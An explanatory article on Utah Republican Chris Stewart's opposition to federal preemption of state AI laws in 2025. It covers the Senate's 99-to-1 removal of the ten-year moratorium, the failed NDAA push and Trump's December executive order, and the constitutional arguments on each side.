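# Chris Stewart's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025

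## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and its defeat, May to July 2025

Chris Stewart is a Republican who represented Utah's 2nd congressional district in the US House from January 2013 until he resigned in September 2023. Since November 2025, when he co-founded the advocacy group Public First, he has opposed federal attempts to override state laws on artificial intelligence. Before entering politics he served 14 years in the Air Force, flying rescue helicopters and B-1B bombers, and then wrote thrillers and popular history and ran a consulting company. In Congress he voted with President Trump's position about 95 per cent of the time. He also spent "nearly a decade" on the House Intelligence Committee, as he put it in the Deseret News (2026). He told an interviewer for KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* that his committee work drew him into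 the argument over AI rules.

The argument over preemption was already under way when Stewart joined it. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. Its supporters tried again by other means in the autumn, and both sides kept arguing about what the first ban would have done and why it failed.

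### Preemption and a moratorium

Under the supremacy clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject, or regulate it so thoroughly that courts treat the whole field as federal. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) gives nuclear power as an example of this "field preemption". Courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, but left many other state laws about the plants in force.

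Preemption usually replaces a state rule with a federal one. A moratorium instead suspends state authority for a set time, leaves the state laws on the books, and does not oblige Congress to supply a standard of its own, as Alvarez (2025) explains in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the measure. Under the 2025 proposal, states could still have passed AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, observed in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could not have enforced these laws, so few would have bothered to pass them.

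Congress had blocked state rules before without writing federal ones. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while also cutting federal controls on them. But the act did not affect state laws on airport zoning, pilots' licences or lost luggage. Bullock found no precedent for suspending a very wide category of state law without replacing it, as the 2025 proposal would have done.

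### The House text and a Utah law

Section 43201(c) of the House bill would have barred state and local governments, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned against the clause, reprinted the text in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The bill defined automated decision systems especially broadly, to include any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences or replaces a human decision. Software that ranks job applicants or tenants would qualify, even if people would not ordinarily call it AI.

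The drafters made two exceptions. One was for laws that help AI along, and a law had to meet three conditions to qualify:

- its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, ease its deployment, or streamline procedures such as permits and procurement;
- it put no substantive requirement on AI systems, unless federal law imposed that requirement or a general law imposed it equally on comparable systems that do not use AI;
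- any fee or bond it charged was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

Because the word "and" joins these conditions, it was unclear whether the moratorium would cover general laws. Under a literal reading, an ordinary consumer-protection statute would meet the second condition but fail the first, since it was not passed to promote AI. Courts might well have avoided that result. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that they could read ambiguous language narrowly and apply the ban only to laws directly about AI.

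The other exception covered any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". House Republicans added it shortly before the bill reached the floor, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since 1 May 2024, shows how these provisions would have worked. The act requires certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, which is software that produces text, speech or images. Other businesses must say so if a consumer asks. The moratorium would have covered this duty because it regulates the use of AI systems. The exception for laws that ease deployment would not have applied, because the duty's purpose is to inform consumers. Nor would the exception for general laws, because the duty singles out generative AI. The act would have remained law, but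 until 2035 Utah could have enforced the duty only to the extent that breaking it was a crime. Cantwell listed the act among the laws that the moratorium would block.

Other parts of Utah's system had better prospects. The same act created a state Office of AI Policy, and Utah runs a regulatory "sandbox" in which companies work with the state to test products and safeguards. Both look more like measures that ease deployment, but Kirk Cullimore, the Republican state senator who sponsored most of Utah's AI legislation, said in KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws* that the draft was "so broad that it potentially encompassed all of that stuff". Another recent Utah law, H.B. 238, extended the state's definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The criminal exception in the House text would have protected that law, but the Senate's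 drafters dropped the exception, and Alvarez concluded that the ban could then have covered H.B. 238.

### The Senate version and the broadband money

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Few people outside Congress had noticed the AI clause. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said several House members had told his team they did not know about the clause when they voted.

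Republicans held 53 seats in the Senate, short of the 60 votes most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster. The package was a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass by simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, however, any senator may object to a provision in such a bill that doesn't belong in a budget, and waiving the objection takes 60 votes. A ban on enforcing state laws, with nothing tying it to the budget, was easy to challenge under this rule.

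Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium, in his text of 5 June, a condition for receiving funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which pays for internet connections. Alvarez judged the link so loose that the ban would still have bound every state, including those that took no new money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, let the provision stay in the bill at one point in June, which surprised some senators. She also raised concerns about it, and Cruz revised the wording to tie enforcement more closely to the broadband funds.

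There was also a dispute over how much money a state would have put at risk by continuing to enforce its AI laws. The bill added $500 million to a programme that already had $42.5 billion. On the narrow reading, the state would have lost its claim to the new money only. Alvarez thought the revised text probably covered the whole programme. A state might have given up a share of $500 million, but few could have turned down their share of $42.5 billion, so on Alvarez's reading the supposedly voluntary condition would have worked much like the House ban. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* records that lawyers and lobbyists were still arguing over the point late in the process. The clause died before anyone had settled it. Cullimore expected the conditional version to sideline Utah's laws as well.

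### Republicans on both sides

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) named the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks among the moratorium's supporters, and described it as the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. Supporters wanted to avoid a "patchwork" of different state rules, and they pointed to competition with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws" by creating a single national standard, but the bill contained no such standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) argued more carefully that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework.

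Much of the resistance came from Republican state officials. In May the attorneys general of 40 states, including Utah's Derek Brown, signed a letter to congressional leaders opposing the ban (KSL, *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws*). More than 260 state lawmakers sent their own letter, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Eight Republican legislators from six states, including two from Utah, spoke against the measure at an event organised by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) noted that Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of the most conservative representatives, also opposed it. Cochrane (2025) of the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, warned in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* that Congress was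 about to sideline the states just as AI began to upend American society.

In a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, 55 per cent of Americans opposed the moratorium, 18 per cent supported it, and more than a quarter were unsure.

Utah's Republicans were unusually active in opposing the moratorium. Doug Fiefia, a first-term state representative who had worked at Google, wrote a letter in June that the Utah House leadership and 62 state senators and representatives sent to the state's congressional delegation. They argued that a blanket moratorium would "undermine state sovereignty" and freeze progress where policymakers were working with industry, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The signers included House Speaker Mike Schultz and Democrats.

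The signatories had different aims. Fiefia objected on principle, saying that states are laboratories for policy and that Washington should not overreach. Cox and Cullimore had a narrower complaint and could have accepted a better-drafted preemption clause. Cox, the governor, agreed that "a hodgepodge" of state laws could make the country lose its lead in AI, and hoped the final text would stop bad regulation but spare Utah's "smart type of regulation". Cullimore would have accepted federal conditions aimed at "foundational regulations", meaning state rules on what technology AI companies may develop.

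### The five-year deal and the vote

On the last weekend of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and persistent critic of large technology companies. The deal cut the moratorium to five years. The moratorium's sponsors had by then renamed it a "temporary pause" and added more exceptions. IAPP reported that Cruz told the Senate the president had called the deal "a terrific agreement".

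Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She said the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework. On the Senate floor she listed AI and privacy bills that Congress had failed to pass, and said the states had acted instead. She and Cantwell offered an amendment to strike the moratorium.

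Cruz then conceded and proposed accepting the amendment by voice vote, which records no names, but Blackburn asked for a roll call, according to Axios (2025). The Senate Press Gallery's floor log for 1 July 2025 lists the start of voting at 4:09 a.m. and the result at 4:24 a.m. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment.

The count is a poor guide to how many senators wanted to leave state AI laws alone. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, as did Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who had said in May that "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states", Fortune (2025) reported. Once the compromise had collapsed, a vote to keep the clause had little practical value and could have endangered the bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that some conservatives were uneasy about voting for a package that included the AI provision, and that the amendment removed that difficulty.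 Republican leaders had no votes to spare, as the Senate passed the whole bill later that day by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

Although Alvarez opposed the moratorium, she also did not read the 99-to-1 vote as near-unanimous support for state regulation. She thought the proposal failed because Cruz had to alter it to fit the rules of reconciliation, and because its vague language covered more than he publicly claimed. Blackburn's statement supports this reading, since she wanted federal rules in place first and did not object to their overriding state law.

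The Republican opposition was still real. Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to work with Democrats to remove the clause, and Axios reported that the clause had struggled to find enough support to stay in the bill. If every Democrat voted to strike it, four Republican votes would be enough to succeed. The record indicates that the moratorium lacked a majority, but it does not show how many of the 99 senators who voted to strike it would have opposed preemption with federal safeguards.

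The moratorium's defeat left nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending, according to *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* in Reason, a magazine that regretted the outcome. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought the loss of Republican support might deter Congress from reviving the moratorium soon, but House Republican leaders were working on a new attempt by mid-November.

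### Stewart's position before November 2025

Stewart has no recorded statement on the moratorium from May, June or July. On 13 June, eight days after Cruz released his text, Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, published Stewart's *AI can sharpen America's edge in the Pacific*. The article did not mention state laws. It urged the Pentagon to field AI faster and accept more risk in doing so, because China was moving ahead.

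On 15 October the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, named Stewart chair of its new AI team. He said in *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) that the team's approach "takes inspiration from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan", and spoke of innovation, economic growth and American values. The administration had voiced concern in that plan about "states with burdensome AI regulations". Stewart took no position on that concern, and his first recorded opposition to preemption dates from November 2025.

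## The defence bill, the executive order and the founding of Public First, November to December 2025

### Preemption returns in the defence bill

In the week of 17 November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News, a newsletter about Congress, that he was considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), as Feiner reported in *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill*. Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, and leaders often try to attach other measures to it because few members want to vote against it.

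The NDAA is not a reconciliation bill, so the Byrd Rule, which had forced Cruz to tie his moratorium to broadband money, did not apply. But the bill needed some Democratic votes to pass the Senate. Scalise also started late. MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the House and the Senate had each passed a version without preemption. Any AI clause therefore had to be added during the final negotiations between the two chambers' armed services committees. Scalise published no text. Bullock thought the clause might closely resemble the summer's moratorium because it came so late, though some of the proposals in circulation would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards.

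On 18 November Trump wrote on Truth Social that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. He asked Republicans in Congress to put preemption into the defence bill or pass it separately, so that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America" (Reason, 2025).

Two days later a draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" leaked, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The draft would have set up a task force to challenge state laws, and it threatened to withhold federal funds. Republican leaders urged Trump to delay the order while they worked on the defence bill, according to a report by The Hill that the blog spiegelstuff (2025) copied.

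The AI industry was campaigning for the same result, mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). It had started in August with the backing of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) also listed the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway among its supporters. The group had more than $100 million to spend, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had co-sponsored an AI safety bill called the RAISE Act.

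Leading the Future also had an advocacy arm, Build American AI, which would run advertisements about legislation instead of candidates, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). On the day of Trump's post, Nathan Leamer, who runs the arm, published a picture of himself at the White House and said he was there to discuss "the need for a national AI framework", CNBC reported in a story reposted as Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing uniform national policy* (2025). The $10 million campaign began on 24 November and urged Congress to override stricter state laws with a federal framework.

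### The launch of Public First

Stewart and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, announced Public First the next day. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit that had organised Republican state legislators against the moratorium. The New York Times reported that AI safety activists, employees of the AI company Anthropic and donors loosely tied to effective altruism had been discussing for some time how to counter Leading the Future. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*, which summarised the Times report, described Carson as the leader of the new network.

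The founders planned three bodies:

- Public First, a nonprofit for public education and advocacy, which does not have to disclose its donors and now operates as Public First Action;
- Defending Our Values, a super PAC for Republican candidates, which Stewart leads and which registered on 25 November, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks election money;
- Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC for Democratic candidates.

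They later added a third super PAC that can support candidates of either party, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). They hoped to raise $50 million for the 2026 elections, about half of what Leading the Future had announced. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the blogger danieleth argued that this could be enough, because in a primary the first advertisements make a candidate's name known and each further dollar achieves less. The smaller spender is therefore at less of a disadvantage than the totals suggest. He also expected politicians to side with voters, most of whom wanted more regulation, once they knew that side had money too. He plainly favoured Public First and wrote before it had spent anything.

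In the launch release, Stewart and Carson said they would elect candidates "committed to defending the public interest" against groups trying to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation* quoted Stewart from The Hill's report: "This isn't a partisan issue." He described what was at stake as "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created". "We've seen what happens when government fails to act on other emerging technologies," he said, adding that the stakes were enormous this time and "we can't afford to make the same missteps."

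This statement does not mention state laws or preemption. Stewart did not say which earlier technologies he meant, and "government" could equally mean the federal government or Utah's. A supporter of a single strict federal law could have signed it. Carson's part, which Urwin quoted in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, does not mention preemption either. Carson spoke of "guardrails" and of risks to children, jobs, national security and humanity.

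The case that Stewart opposed preemption in November 2025 therefore rests on his joining Public First. He and Carson presented the group as a counterweight to "anti-safeguard super PACs", the largest of which had begun a campaign to override state laws the day before. By February 2026, Public First publicly listed opposition to preemption as one of its positions.

Stewart launched Public First at an awkward time for a Republican with his ties, six weeks after the America First Policy Institute put him in charge of its AI team and one week after Trump called for a federal standard.

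### Why the defence bill went ahead without preemption

On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", but that Republicans were "still looking at other places", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). The negotiators released the final text late on Sunday 7 December, and it contained no AI preemption.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the late push to add preemption to the defence bill, with the support of Republican congressional leaders. They failed to win over members of the defence committees in both chambers, who controlled the bill, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules. John Thune, the Senate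 majority leader, said the White House was looking for wording that "preserves states' rights" and that "both sides are kind of dug in."

Democrats had little reason to help. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of the most left-wing House Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption or moratorium in the bill. Several Republican lawmakers and governors also opposed it. Josh Hawley, who had fought the moratorium in the summer, called the new clause "terrible" and wanted it kept out of the bill.

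Public First was only a week old when Scalise gave up, so it is very unlikely to have decided the outcome. Carson, speaking for Americans for Responsible Innovation, claimed a victory for the wider movement. In a statement summarised in MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025), he said the industry's "rushed attempt to sneak preemption through Congress" had set off a movement "that clapped back".

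### The executive order of 11 December

Unable to use the defence bill, Trump announced on 8 December that he would sign an executive order that week. He wrote that there "must be only One Rulebook" if the country was to keep its lead in AI. He signed the order on 11 December, and the Federal Register published it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a milder title than the draft's.

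Trump opened the order with three complaints about state laws. He said they created "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes that makes compliance more challenging", especially for start-ups. He also said some states required companies to "embed ideological bias within models", citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that he said might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. His third complaint was that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said that until Congress passed one, his administration would act against "the most onerous and excessive laws".

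At the signing, Trump said, "We want to have one central source of approval," and added that China was unified "because there is one vote and that's President Xi" (Deseret News, 2025). Sacks said state legislatures had taken up more than a thousand AI bills and passed over a hundred: "You've got 50 states running in 50 different directions." Much of this legislation did not require companies to get approval. Under Utah's disclosure law, for example, no company needs the state's permission to launch a product.

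Trump gave tasks to several parts of the government:

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and pick out those the task force should challenge | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce secretary | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some of the remaining federal broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
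| All agencies | Assess whether they can make discretionary grants depend on a state's AI laws | None |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law on deception preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list, to begin |
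| White House advisers on AI and on science | Draft a preemption law for Congress | None |

The two funding measures resemble the summer's moratorium. The broadband condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building connections, and only as far as federal law allows. That is less than the $42.5 billion that Alvarez had thought the Senate clause might put at risk. The grant condition could reach further. A state that already had an offending law could still receive a grant if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. As under the moratorium, the law would stay on the books without effect, but this would depend on each state's agreement for each grant.

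Public discussion often misread the order's exceptions, which apply only to the bill that the advisers are to draft. That bill may not propose to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and the administration may add other topics. No such limit applies to the task force, the Commerce list or the funding conditions. Sacks said that state rules on child safety would be exempt. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* saw the exceptions and a greater emphasis on Congress as the main changes from the leaked draft, and took them as a sign that the White House knew how popular such state laws were. The Center for American Progress's *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* objected that the administration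 had not kept its promise to exempt these laws, and the order's wording supports that objection.

Two Utah laws from 2025 show how the future bill's exceptions would work. S.B. 180 requires police agencies to have an AI policy and to disclose when they use AI to write reports, so it would be exempt from preemption as a rule on the state's own use of AI. H.B. 452 regulates chatbots for mental health treatment. It would be exempt only where it counted as child protection, unless the administration added an exception that covered it. Until Congress passed such a bill, the Commerce Department could list either law if it judged it onerous and in conflict with the order's policy.

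### Why the order could not cancel a state law

An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, not one of the federal laws that the supremacy clause places above state law. It can displace a state law only through a power that the Constitution or an act of Congress already provides. Three days before the signing, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that an executive order could not supersede state law but an act of Congress could. Brianna Titone, a Colorado state representative, told Governing that the order violated the separation of powers because only Congress may preempt state law.

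The order's drafters evidently knew this, since each of its measures relies on someone else's authority. The task force has to persuade a judge, and one of its main arguments would be that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. Courts strike down some state laws on this ground even where Congress has not acted, and Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, stressed that no state may regulate as if it were Congress. A court would still have to find that a particular law exceeded the state's authority.

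The Federal Trade Commission's part in the executive order relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The theory is that a state law making a company alter a model's truthful answers forces the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. The Economic Standard called this theory novel and untested, and expected immediate challenges to it. It added that executive action alone cannot displace the states' long-standing authority over employment, housing, health care, insurance and consumer protection.

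Even so, the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant can discourage a legislature long before a court rules. By June 2026, the Commerce Department's list and the Federal Trade Commission's statement were overdue, according to WLF (2026), the blog of a pro-business legal foundation. The Justice Department had joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its lawsuit against Colorado.

### Reactions to the order

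Carson called the order a "dud" on the day of the signing and predicted that it would "hit a brick wall in the courts". He thought its reading of the commerce clause was "flimsy and overly broad", and complained that it attacked state safeguards without offering a federal replacement. Some conservatives also had doubts. In *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, Jipping and Malcolm (2025) hoped that Trump's approach would respect federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. They called federalism "a critical safeguard for our liberty".

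Utah's Republicans split much as they had in the summer. Fiefia called the order "an overreaching act" that disregarded the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. He told KSL that he supported a single national framework, provided Congress wrote it after open debate (*Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*). Shortly before Trump signed the order, Governor Cox had suggested a different one "focused on human flourishing".

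Cullimore was less worried, as he thought Trump was targeting California, Colorado and New York, which wanted to regulate the models themselves, and that Utah could still regulate how businesses use AI with their customers. He told Cabrera that the exceptions "seriously" reduced his concerns, although they would not protect Utah from the task force (*What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*, 2025). But he objected to presidents legislating by executive order.

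Only Carson used the word "dud". Cabrera, KSL and the Deseret News did not quote Stewart, and no reaction by him to the order is on record from December 2025.

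## Stewart's case for letting states act, and the replies to it

### Why Stewart wants AI rules

Stewart's interest in AI rules began on the House Intelligence Committee, which helped approve Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought AI into military intelligence. In an interview published on 9 June, he told the Deseret News (2026) that no one understood the importance of beating China in AI better than he did. But Maven had also shown him the technology's risks.

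He told the newspaper that his concerns were "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released". He wanted the testing so that people would know what threats a model posed. He had pursued child protection in Congress, where in January 2023 he proposed a federal law to keep children under 16 off social media. He may have had social media in mind when he said at the launch of Public First that government had failed to act on earlier technologies.

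Other conservatives also wanted tests before release. In May 2026 more than 60 "America First" figures, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, urged the White House to make government vetting of the most powerful systems mandatory, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026). Stewart used milder language in June, asking for "reasonable guidelines". In a Public First Action press release of 30 June, which Axios quoted, he again named children among his concerns, but added American workers and keeping advanced technology away from China.

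### The steps of his argument

Stewart made his case against overriding state laws in pieces, over eight months. Put in order, the steps are:

1. The United States must stay ahead in AI. "America cannot afford to fall behind," he said when the America First Policy Institute appointed him on 15 October 2025.
2. Government must set rules in time. At the launch of Public First on 25 November 2025 he warned against repeating past "missteps".
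3. Leadership depends on trust as well as speed. In the Deseret News on 23 February 2026 he wrote that America must lead "not just in speed, but also in trustworthiness", and cited his meetings with allies and adversaries while on the Intelligence Committee.
4. Utah can regulate without damaging its economy. In the same article he wrote that the state "understands how to foster growth without sacrificing accountability".
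5. Washington should therefore not have stopped Utah. In the June interview he was "disappointed" that the White House had moved to prevent state-level rules, after it helped to defeat a Utah bill on AI transparency.

The first three steps would support AI rules from any level of government. The fourth is about Utah, and resembles Governor Cox's plea in 2025 to spare his state's "smart type of regulation". Someone could accept all four steps and still want Congress to override the laws of California or Colorado. To defend state power in general, Stewart would need another premise about federalism. He is not known to have argued from the Tenth Amendment or to have called the states laboratories, but other conservatives have done both.

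### What the Constitution allows

Some opponents of the moratorium argued that Congress had no power to pass it. Singh (2025), a Wyoming state representative, wrote in *Defending The Tenth Amendment In The Big, Beautiful Bill* that a ten-year ban would undermine the Tenth Amendment. An article in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, said the amendment reserves "the power to regulate emerging technologies" to the states. Outside the conservative movement, Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* also called the House text "likely unconstitutional under the Tenth Amendment".

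This is weak as a general claim. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court reads that power broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress ban cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use. Congress has a much clearer claim to regulate a California company that sells a chatbot to people in Utah, because the sale crosses state lines.

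Opponents of preemption have a stronger argument in the rule against "commandeering". Congress may not order a state legislature to pass a law or refrain from passing one, or make state officials run a federal programme. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting. The court said that a valid preemption clause must rest on one of Congress's powers and regulate private actors, whereas the betting law gave orders to states.

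The House moratorium looked a little like the betting law, since it told states what they could not enforce and set no federal rules for companies. But Congress used similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, which the court approved of in *Murphy* because in substance it gives airlines a right to set their own fares and routes. Judges could have read the moratorium the same way, as giving AI companies a ten-year right to operate free of state AI rules.

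The commandeering objection is stronger where a state law governs the state itself. Utah, for example, requires its police agencies to have an AI policy. If Congress blocked that requirement, it would be interfering in how Utah runs its police, which is harder to describe as regulating private business.

The Senate's broadband condition raised the separate question of coercion, because Congress may attach conditions to federal money but may not use the money to coerce states. RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) called the condition "blatant federal coercion". It also cited Cruz's 2016 accusation that the Obama administration had used education grants to "effectively blackmail" states into adopting the Common Core school standards.

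The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the legal test for coercion is hard to meet. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that Congress had coerced states by threatening to withhold all their Medicaid funds, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. Divided equally among the states, the new $500 million in broadband money would have come to $10 million each, and the full $42.5 billion to $850 million each. The larger amount would be a serious sum for a small state, though paid only once.

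Unclear wording in a federal statute can also help states, because courts have traditionally presumed that Congress does not mean to displace state law in fields that states have long governed. Hung (2026) considers how this presumption applies to AI. Congress can still override state law if it does so plainly, and in 2016 the Supreme Court declined to apply the presumption to a statute that expressly preempted state law. Wording would still matter a great deal. A later article in Just Security criticised a White House proposal for relying on the phrase "undue burden", which has no settled meaning in preemption law, so judges would have to decide which state laws survived.

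Some supporters of preemption also overstate what the Constitution requires. On 1 December 2025 the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, based its case for preemption partly on "the constitutional imperative of an integrated national market" and said those who spoke of states' rights misunderstood federalism. Frazier told the House Judiciary Committee that Congress's silence on a national issue does not license states to act. These are good reasons to think Congress may legislate, but they do not make a state's AI law invalid before Congress acts.

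The Supreme Court made such a law harder to attack in 2023, when it rejected a commerce-clause challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farmers who bore the cost were in other states. The federal government can still win particular cases, but each state's law has to be challenged separately. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that the Justice Department's task force had its first success in April 2026, in xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act.

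Congress could preempt most state laws on private companies' AI with a clearly worded statute. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether it should do so as a matter of policy.

### Experiments that cross state lines

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Conservatives who oppose preemption often invoke this idea of states as laboratories. The Heritage Foundation's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* argued that AI is too complex and changes too fast for one "silver bullet" from Washington. Fiefia, the Utah representative who had organised his colleagues against the moratorium, pointed to the state's regulatory sandbox and told KSL that the moratorium would stop states from "refining guardrails and learning through hands-on policy".

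Conservatives who favor preemption doubt that states can experiment without risk to the rest of the country. The American Spectator's *Don’t Let California Write America’s AI Laws* accepted that states should ordinarily experiment, but argued that with "truly borderless technologies" a strict law in one state stifles other approaches elsewhere. A company that trains one model for the whole country can't cheaply build another for each state, so it has a reason to follow the rules of the strictest large market. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* called this the "California Spillover Effect" and predicted that the biggest states would set the baseline for everyone.

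How much a state's law affects people in other states depends on what it regulates. A company can show a disclosure notice to users in Utah and leave it out in Idaho, so Utah's disclosure law is a local experiment. But a state law on how a company trains or tests a model affects everyone who uses that model. The laboratory argument is therefore weaker for the testing before release that Stewart wants than for his concerns about privacy and children.

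The argument from accountability faces the same difficulty. The conservative writer Justin Haskins, in the Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn’t end with artificial intelligence*, objected that the 2025 proposals would "centralize AI policymaking in Washington". George P. Bush, a former Texas land commissioner, agreed in *To beat China on AI, we must block mishmash of state rules* (2025) that local governments are often more accountable than federal officials, but he thought AI "too big, too fast-moving, and too vital for a piecemeal approach". If California's rules become the national standard, Utah's voters will live under laws made by people they cannot vote out, whereas they do at least elect members of Congress.

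But the Senate's version of the moratorium might have made this worse. As an article in The Daily Signal pointed out, California has a budget of $325 billion and could have given up the broadband money to keep its AI laws, while a conservative state with a budget of $4 billion could not. The states that Republicans most wanted to restrain would have been the most able to keep regulating AI. A direct ban like the one in the House bill would have avoided this problem.

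### Removing state rules before Congress has its own

Many conservatives objected mainly to the timing of preemption. Blackburn wrote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, after the July 2025 vote, that state governments were "standing in the gap" left by Congress. Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, in an article that Fox News also ran, called the states "the first line of defense against Big Tech" and named Utah among the leaders. Maginnis supported Trump's executive order but warned in Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* that if the order chilled state authority and Congress then failed to act, the result would be "a regulatory vacuum".

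The American Spectator's article countered that a growing body of state law would make a federal bargain "virtually impossible", and that Congress therefore had to pass a moratorium first.

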